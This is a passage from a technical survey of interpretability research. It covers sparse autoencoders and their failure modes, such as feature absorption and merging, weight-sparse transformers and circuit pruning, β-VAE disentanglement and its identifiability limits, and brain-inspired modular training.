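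The difference between h and the approximation may contain something the network uses. In a survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain how to keep this error from distorting an experiment. To test a feature, a researcher changes the coefficients from z to z′ and gives the network

h′ = h + D(z′) − D(z)

This changes h only by the effect of the edit. Replacing h with D(z′) would also remove the reconstruction error, and any change in the output could be due to that removal.

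If engineers impose a mistaken prior during training, the network may become less accurate, as on ARC-Easy. Imposing it after training does not affect the network's accuracy but causes mistakes in the description of the network, and these are harder to notice. Takahashi and colleagues point out that when an autoencoder has no item for a concept, researchers cannot tell whether the network lacks the concept or the autoencoder missed it.

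Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which autoencoders for networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks in several settings. Readable items therefore do not prove that an autoencoder has succeeded, because some apparently learned concepts may reflect patterns in the text that survive in an untrained network.

### What an autoencoder's design allows it to find

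*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the encoder's design determines which concepts a sparse autoencoder can isolate. With a ReLU encoder, an item is active wherever a weighted sum of the network's activity exceeds a threshold, that is, on one side of a flat boundary. If a network represents small, medium and large objects as points successively further along one direction, an item can respond to large objects only, or to medium and large ones, but no single item can respond to medium ones only. JumpReLU, a variant that outputs zero below a learned threshold, has the same limitation.

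A TopK encoder keeps only the k most strongly activated items for each input, so the region where an item is active is closer to a wedge than to one side of a boundary. This can separate concepts that lie in different directions. But k is the same for every input, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others.

| Encoder | What it assumes about concepts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
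| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others | Concepts that lie between others |
| TopK | Concepts differ in direction and need equally many dimensions | Concepts with more than k dimensions |
| SpaDE | Distance separates concepts | Concepts that are not separated by distance |

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, where each cluster represented a concept. They scored how well single autoencoder units matched a cluster, with 1 meaning no false alarms and no misses. Units in ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. In a second test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

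Hindupur and colleagues then designed SpaDE, which measures how far the network's activity is from a set of learned reference points and activates the closest ones. The number activated varies between inputs. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On DINOv2, an image network, its best items matched each of ten object classes more closely than those of the other designs, and some responded to parts such as dogs' ears and snouts. The artificial tests favour SpaDE because it was designed around the two properties that they vary. The researchers do not claim that it is the best design in general, and they studied only concepts that exclude one another.

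Some concepts don't fit a single dictionary item. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points around a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to capture such a shape, either with a group of directions that together span it or with a set of landmark points along it. Either way, a researcher has to recognise that several items belong together. In *Interpretable Artificial and Natural Intelligence*, Harvard CRISP, the research group behind SpaDE, lists further assumptions that may fail, including that concepts are independent over time.

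### Why a short description might use human concepts

The case for sparsity as a human-like prior depends on the world containing many kinds of things, only a few of which are present in any one scene or sentence. If people's concepts pick out these things, then learning to describe each input with a few items from a long list should produce a list similar to the list of human concepts. Olshausen and Field conjectured that natural images have this structure, and the edge-like features their sparse code learned support the conjecture for small image patches.

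However, people want more from concepts than short descriptions. Someone who sees a robin can think of it as both a robin and a bird. The second concept is redundant given the first, but it lets them apply what they know about birds. A sparsity penalty discourages this redundancy. Some representations may also not be naturally sparse. Harvard CRISP describes work suggesting that vision transformers represent each part of an image as a blend of typical examples.

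### Splitting, absorption and merging

Feature splitting occurs when one item in a small dictionary becomes several narrower items in a larger one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, recounted in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), in which an item for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three items for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting also happens when sparsity is part of training. Elhage and colleagues found a unit for hexadecimal numbers in a small SoLU model, whereas a larger one had units for particular hexadecimal characters. Splitting need not harm interpretability, because people can recognise the pieces and regroup them.

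In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious problem, which they call feature absorption. They studied an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One item seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate item for "short" carried the information about the first letter instead. When the experimenters removed this part of the "short" item, ablating the item no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the letter.

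The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. With one dictionary item for each direction, the word "short" activates both items, and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the second item points halfway between the two directions, it can represent the word by itself with a coefficient of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, and nothing changes for other words that start with S. But the first item now means "starts with S, except for 'short'", which no person would choose as a concept.

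Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. They confirmed this in a toy experiment with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the item for that feature absorbed the more general one. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. A researcher who used one item to monitor for deceptive behaviour could therefore miss cases that a more specific item had absorbed.

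Merging can happen even when the features are independent. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six items can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while one with nine can have an item for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. The penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, as with absorption, because it depends on how many items are active, not on the dictionary's size. In the earlier rotated code, the same reduction raised the penalty for each feature on its own, but an autoencoder with spare items can avoid this by keeping separate items for each feature and for the pair.

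Leask and colleagues looked for merged items by training a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. It broke an item for Einstein down into several others, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". People have a concept of Einstein as well as these more general ones, so neither dictionary is wrong, but dictionary size partly determines which concepts a researcher finds. Small dictionaries were also incomplete, since adding certain items from a larger one improved their reconstructions. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

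More data of the same kind would not remove these ambiguities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction-based objective can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. Even when features are separable, the result can depend heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

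An autoencoder can also reconstruct its input well without finding either the true features or the sparse solution that its penalty favours. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with nested features, expecting either full recovery or merging. Neither happened in any run. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their items typically pointed well away from the true features, and about ten times as many were active as in the true code. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings.

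## Sparse weights, in which each unit has few connections

In a network with sparse weights, most weights are exactly zero, so each unit takes input from and sends output to only a few others. Sparse activity limits how many units respond to an input, but each of those units may still pass its value to every unit in the next layer. Someone who knows what a unit responds to may therefore be unable to follow how the network uses that unit's value. People's explanations of how things work often include only a few connections too, as when someone explains why a lamp came on by mentioning the switch and the wiring but not the rest of the house.

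Sparse weights also favour features that line up with units. In the earlier example with two features and two units, the next layer could undo the rotation without losing accuracy, but recovering A and B separately would take two non-zero weights per feature, compared with one in the aligned code. Unlike the aligned code's advantage under a penalty on activity, its advantage under sparse weights does not depend on how rarely A and B occur.

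### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. They directly fixed the number of non-zero weights, whereas an L1 penalty does not specify how many weights remain non-zero.

After each ordinary training update, the algorithm keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 and may keep two, they become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The next update still changes the zeroed weights, so a weight can return if it becomes one of the largest. The model starts dense, and the number of weights it may keep usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty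 that approximates the number of non-zero weights, but models trained with it made slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

The models also have mildly sparse activity, with one value in four non-zero in most places in the network. Adding this to sparse weights helped, but making activity much sparser gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and circuit size. One component stayed dense, a table of which token (word or word piece) tends to follow which. Anyone can interpret the table by looking up an entry, and because it stores common pairs, the sparse weights don't have to.

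### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to continue with ".add" if a variable was defined earlier as a set and "+=" if it was defined as a string.

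For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Each position in the list is a channel. Gao and colleagues divided the network into nodes, the smallest parts available. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

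Their pruning algorithm gives every node an adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the algorithm freezes the node at its average activity over the training text. The weights stay fixed while the algorithm adjusts these numbers to minimise

(loss on the task) + k · (number of nodes kept)

Here k sets the penalty for each node. Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump with no slope to follow, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. It then adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

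Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Each circuit is sufficient for its task in the sense that it reaches the target loss while every other node is frozen. Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits are necessary by freezing only the nodes in the circuit. This severely damaged performance.

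Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the layers while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more places to put the same number of non-zero weights, and fewer of them per unit.

### Closing a string and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple and interpreted their circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, a part of an attention layer that computes a query, a key and a value for each token. For each token, the head combines the values of earlier tokens, giving most weight to those whose keys best match the token's query.

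In the first feedforward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query of the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The model then writes a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

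The two neurons and the two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Some but not all of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the whole training text.

The bracket-counting circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a residual channel as a measure of nesting depth. A second head checks whether this average exceeds a threshold, and if so the model outputs two closing brackets.

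Because the circuit averages its signal over tokens, the same number of open brackets produces a lower average in a longer list. Suppose that the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, and that the model treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average also falls to 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and found it in the complete, unpruned model. They also correctly predicted that unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list would make the model write two closing brackets. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

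These predictions are better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit, because they concern inputs that were not used to find it. But the bracket circuit is less tidy than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out other parts with 1,217 more edges. The researchers also removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled two values to compensate. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

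### Whether a single weight has a meaning

A circuit shows what a set of weights does in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for descriptions of single weights that hold across all the text a model normally processes. Their descriptions state when a weight matters but not what it computes.

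They tested each weight in four steps:

1. They set the weight to zero and recorded how much the model's prediction changed at each position in a collection of text.
2. They gave a language model the positions that accounted for 90% of the change, with eight tokens of context on either side. It proposed 100 short Python functions, each meant to pick out the positions where the weight matters. One such function is true when the current token is "import" or "from".
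3. They scored each function by restoring the weight at only some positions, and kept the function with the highest score.
4. They scored that function again on text that the language model had not seen.

The score uses four losses. L₀ is the loss of the original model, and L₁ is the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere. L(f) is the loss with the weight restored only where the function f is true, and L(not f) is the loss with it restored only where f is false. Then

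recovery = (L₁ − L(f)) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = (L₁ − L(not f)) / (L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where f is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that is always true would get a perfect score of 1 while describing nothing, so the researchers rejected any function that was true at more than half of the positions. Under this rule, a function that picks positions at random scores at most about 0.5.

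They tested the Python model of Gao and colleagues, Pythia-70m (a small dense model trained on varied text), and two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense, from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026). The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed each test. To pass the strictest test, a weight needed an average score, over ten new samples of text, that was above the threshold and clearly above the noise.

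| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text. The gap between them is wider on the strictest test, because most of the dense model's apparent successes depended on the choice of text.

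The absolute rates are low even in the best model, where 85% of the non-zero weights fail the strictest test. The range in the paper's abstract, 12 to 31%, is higher than these figures. The rates are low partly because many weights have almost no measurable effect. Among weights with large effects in the sparse models, about a quarter passed. The descriptions are also limited to short rules about nearby tokens, which cannot easily express whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when its description could mention only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also mention the eight tokens before it. Replacing the language model that wrote the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as lower bounds. They also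 conclude that most parameters of sparse models have explanations, but they include the parameters that are zero, which need no explanation.

Descriptions of a unit's weights can show structure that a description of the unit misses. In the sparse story model, one neuron is most active on verbs of speaking, such as "whispered" and "announced", so its obvious label is "speech verbs". Some of its input weights respond to these verbs, but others lower its activity on verbs of thinking, such as "believed", or respond to punctuation. In the Python model, a neuron for numbers has separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

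### Small circuits that the full network does not use

Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment with two-layer models and three language tasks. In two tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. In the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. Drori then looked for signs that the pruning algorithm was finding circuits that the full model doesn't use.

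In one test, Drori pruned a model that had learned ordinary English to make it do a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The pruned model did this with over 95% accuracy, using only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the genuine pronoun task. A circuit for the nonsense task should not exist at all. A comment on Drori's post suggests that, among a very large number of nodes, the search can find some whose removal has effects that cancel out to produce the desired answer.

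Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed after pruning. One node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the original model its activity at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. In another circuit, the pruned model spread its attention evenly over the sentence, while the original model attended strongly to the name.

A further test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". When the two names have opposite genders, a model can get the right answer either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model got 89% of these sentences right and 81% of those in which both names had the same gender, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times on sentences with opposite genders, and 77 runs reached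 the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs used only the second name, so they failed when both names had the same gender.

Layer normalisation may be one cause. Removing most nodes shrinks the total activity, and layer normalisation then amplifies what is left, so a weak signal favouring the right answer can become a strong one. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so amplification is not the whole problem.

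Drori criticizes the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. The criticism applies only partly to Gao and colleagues, because they froze the removed nodes at their average, while Drori froze them at zero. Drori notes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not meet a stricter standard, under which a node outside the circuit could take any value it normally takes without affecting the task.

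The 16-fold difference in circuit size is the result most vulnerable to this criticism, because it depends entirely on pruning. The explanation of bracket counting is less vulnerable because it correctly predicted errors in the full model. One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to remove. A circuit that works only when exactly the right combination of nodes is removed would then fail.

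Circuits are also difficult to compare between models, because the measured overlap can depend on a tie-breaking rule. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared circuits from a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. The sets of most important attention heads overlapped a great deal when ties between equally scored heads were broken by a fixed rule, but much less when they were broken at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to that of random circuits.

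### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. Much of this is due to hardware, because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. The training method is also inefficient, because it computes updates for weights that are currently zero and leaves many neurons permanently inactive.

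Better software could reduce the compute needed, but Gao and colleagues argue that even special hardware could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They do not expect to train frontier models this way. Barez and colleagues list the compute needed as an open problem, along with keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. In the online comment *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra compute "terrible" but values the certainty the method provides. A weight of exactly zero cannot carry the interference that a small weight might.

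Sparse weights do not remove polysemantic units either. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models may be too narrow. The models' layers have thousands of units, while large sparse autoencoders have millions of dictionary items.

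Circuit size is also only a proxy for how well people can understand a circuit. Gao and colleagues tried a second measure, which tests whether each node's activity can be replaced with just two values, "on" and "off", without hurting performance on the task. A node that passes is easier to explain because its exact strength doesn't matter. Reducing the number of non-zero weights made circuits smaller but generally worsened results on this second measure. The best level of sparsity therefore depends on what a researcher means by interpretable.

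Gao and colleagues designed all 20 tasks to be simple, and each involves a choice between two short continuations. The circuits for harder tasks in more capable models would be very large, because the method describes a network in its smallest parts. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### Sparse descriptions of dense models

Because sparse training takes so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' internal activity to correspond through bridges, which are pairs of maps at each point between layers. One map translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and the other translates it back. In part of the training, the early layers of one model feed into the later layers of the other, and the combination is trained to match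 the dense model's predictions.

They then tested whether an edit to the sparse model has the expected effect on the dense one. In a sparse model with a string-closing circuit similar to the one above, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make a line ending in "return True" look like one ending in "while True", had a weaker effect. These are two chosen examples in four-layer models. A bridge is also an approximation, so it can miss something that the dense model uses, as a sparse autoencoder can. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the compute needed by training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

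Pruning the weights of a finished model takes less compute than training a model with sparse weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a vision transformer, retrained it to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. Zhang limited the amplification that Drori had described and compared circuits that reproduced their own models' decisions equally well. The circuits contained on average 15.0% of all nodes in the original model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned models. The pruned circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Zhang suggests that training with sparse weights can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning only removes connections from a computation that dense training has already organised. The results for sparse training and pruning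 come from different kinds of network, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead rewrite each dense weight matrix W as a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ P · Q

This inserts a new layer of units, each of which reads from a few inputs through P and writes to a few outputs through Q. It can greatly reduce the number of non-zero weights. For example, if W connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs and every weight is 1, it has a million non-zero weights. A single new unit that adds up the inputs and sends the total to every output produces the same result with 2,000. Real matrices are less regular, so the product of P and Q only approximates W. The algorithm usually makes the approximation most accurate for the kinds of activity that occur in the model.

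Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse decompositions, then retrained the remaining non-zero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 on new text, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained with sparse weights from the start. The two models had about the same number of non-zero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuits did little or no harm to the sparse-trained model's performance but did harm the decomposed model's.

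About 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so the result does not show that the decomposition can produce equally readable circuits. Yan and colleagues also tested the method on Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger language model, but replaced only one of its matrices. They warn that the new units, like the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, are not unique and can depend on the data and settings. They inspected six important units from a circuit for comparing numbers, and four appeared to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements.

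The connections through which attention moves information between tokens may be easier to make sparse than weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that cut these connections to about 0.4% of their original number. Models with up to 7 billion weights kept their original loss, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. A reader can more easily see which tokens exchange information, but the weights remain dense, so the reader still has to work out what each unit does with that information.

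Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models are as sparse when described using feedforward neurons as when described using sparse autoencoder features. If this holds widely, researchers could find compact circuits in dense models without changing how the models are trained, although the neurons in those circuits might still be polysemantic.

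## Separate factors and separate modules

Sparsity limits how many features or connections a network uses but does not determine which of them belong together. People usually break things into parts that they can think about one at a time. Someone can say where a ball is without mentioning its colour, and a mechanic can repair a car's brakes without touching the radio. Researchers have tried to build this preference into networks through disentanglement, in which each coordinate of a representation changes with one factor, such as position or colour, and not with the others, and through modularity, in which separate groups of units do separate jobs.

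### Putting a price on information

The best-known disentanglement method, the β-VAE, is a version of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and redraws the image from them. For each coordinate i, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a noise level σᵢ, and the decoder receives the mean plus random noise of that size. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + β · (sum over i of ½ · (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²))

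The second term measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty, but it is pure noise, so it gives the decoder no information. The encoder can convey information only by spreading out the means or reducing the noise, and both raise the penalty. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder, and a larger β increases the penalty for conveying the same information.

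This formula has no term for factors. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest that coordinates line up with factors because the noise in each coordinate is independent and some factors matter more than others for redrawing the image. Suppose position has to be accurate to about 0.1, while size can be off by 0.5. With one coordinate for each factor, the encoder can use noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with two units, mixes the factors, so the noise in both coordinates affects position. The encoder then needs a noise level of 0.1 in both coordinates, which raises the penalty by about 1.5β.

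This argument does not work for factors that matter equally. In one of their experiments, horizontal and vertical position always received equal shares of the available information. By the same reasoning, a model could just as well track position along the two diagonals.

Burgess and colleagues trained two models on images of a blurred spot that varied only in position. With β = 1, the model spread the position over four coordinates, and small changes to a coordinate sometimes made the spot jump or produced two spots. With β = 150, it used two coordinates, and small changes always moved the spot slightly. They also gave a simplified model the true factors of simple white shapes and gradually let it pass on more information. It encoded position first, then size, shape and rotation. This shows which factors are most worth encoding, but it doesn't show that a model can discover them, because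 the experimenters supplied them.

Raising β also makes the redrawn images less accurate, and *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that this happens as the coordinates become more independent. Burgess and colleagues tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by starting with a tight limit on information and relaxing it during training. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that, with the usual Gaussian choices, β only controls how much the codes of different images overlap, so any separation into factors that people recognise is a side effect.

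### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can reliably find the true factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions. They showed that any two or more independent factors can be reversibly remixed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every original factor, yet the new coordinates have exactly the same distribution as the original factors.

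For example, suppose a program draws discs whose position and size are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can remix these two values by replacing each with the point at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian (0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.5 becomes 0), rotating the pair by 45 degrees, and converting both numbers back to percentiles.

| Disc | Position | Size | First new coordinate | Second new coordinate |
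|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Large | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The two discs differ only in size, but both of their new coordinates differ. Rotating two independent standard Gaussians gives two independent standard Gaussians, so the new coordinates are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A second program could pick values for the new coordinates, undo the remixing and draw the disc, producing the same images as the first program with the same frequencies. A learner given only the images cannot determine which program drew them, even though a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other.

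*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem holds even with unlimited data, but also that it covers arbitrary datasets. Real data may have structure that leads some methods to the right answer. Those methods would succeed because they have a built-in assumption that happens to match the data, such as the β-VAE's reliance on factors of unequal importance. People find position and size more natural than the remixed coordinates because they already have a prior that the images do not contain.

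### Luck, and information that can replace it

Locatello and colleagues then tested how reliable the methods are in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven collections of simple images, six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points for each combination. They compared the models on six measures of disentanglement, all of which require knowing the true factors.

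On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point explained the rest. A lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky run with good ones.

The experimenters also found no dependable way to recognise a good run without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures did not reliably track disentanglement. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the dataset and disentanglement measure stayed the same. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the measure changed as well. A researcher studying data whose factors are unknown therefore has little basis for deciding which of 50 models to interpret.

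In most of the methods, the penalty made the noisy values sent to the decoder less correlated. But researchers normally use the means as the representation, and correlations among the means generally rose as the penalty got stronger. More disentangled models also did not reliably learn later tasks from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues did not test whether people found these models easier to understand, which would require user studies.

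Several kinds of extra information can help to identify the factors. The most direct is a label for each factor. A weaker kind is grouping, which marks certain images as sharing a factor without giving its value. If the two discs in the table are grouped this way, a learner can select the original coordinates, where position stays at 0.84, over the new ones, where nothing stays fixed. A system that acts on its surroundings can change one thing at a time and observe the effect, and the order of frames in a video provides information about time. Stronger assumptions about how the factors combine can also be enough. If the data are a weighted sum of independent, non-Gaussian factors, an older method called independent component analysis can recover them.

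### Making long connections expensive

Modularity concerns which units work together. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks often divide into clusters of strongly connected units more cleanly than networks with random weights, and that training can encourage this with little loss of accuracy. But even a network with clear modules can look tangled, because its units come in no particular order. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties on its weights.

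Brains are different, because a long connection takes up more space and energy than a short one. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, use this idea in brain-inspired modular training. They give every unit a position, with each layer laid out in a row, and minimise

(prediction loss) + λ · (sum over connections of length × |weight|)

plus a similar penalty on the constants that units add to their inputs. The length of a connection is A times the horizontal distance between its two units, plus a fixed gap between layers. If A is zero, every connection has the same length and the formula becomes the ordinary L1 penalty. In their experiments with formulas, A was 2 and the gap 0.1. A connection straight up to the next layer therefore had length 0.1, while one from one edge of the network to the other had length 2.1, so the same weight incurred 21 times the penalty.

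Small changes to the weights can leave two strongly connected units far apart. So every 200 steps, the algorithm swaps each of the units with the largest total weights with another unit in its layer if this shortens the connections. On a small test problem, an L1 penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network with no visible modules. The distance penalty and the swaps each helped, and together they produced two clearly separate modules.

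The resulting diagrams often match the structure of the task. When one output depended only on the first and third inputs and the other only on the second and fourth, the network split into two parallel parts. When the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², one layer had three active units, one for each square. When the output was the distance between two points, one layer had a single active unit that closely tracked the squared distance, which must be computed before taking the square root.

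Liu and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo 59. It formed three modules, two of which arranged the numbers in a circle. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. The modules therefore seem to supply partial evidence that works only in combination. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters in a majority vote, but a vote among three reliable voters should still give the right answer without one of them.

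The effect on performance depended on the task.

| Task | Ordinary training | Brain-inspired modular training |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 59, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Two independent formulas, loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Shared squares, loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between points, loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |

Liu and colleagues call these drops modest. The errors are still small, but the last one is about 11 times as large as with ordinary training. The evidence for interpretability comes mainly from their own inspection of diagrams, all of small networks, and they say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scale. The diagrams include every weight, but the weak ones are too thin to see, so the networks look slightly sparser than they are. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, by contrast, most weights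 are exactly zero.

Modules do not guarantee interpretable units either. In a small transformer that had to infer the slope of a line from one example, pairs of units encoded the slope jointly and nonlinearly, and no single unit determined it.

### Making neighbours respond alike

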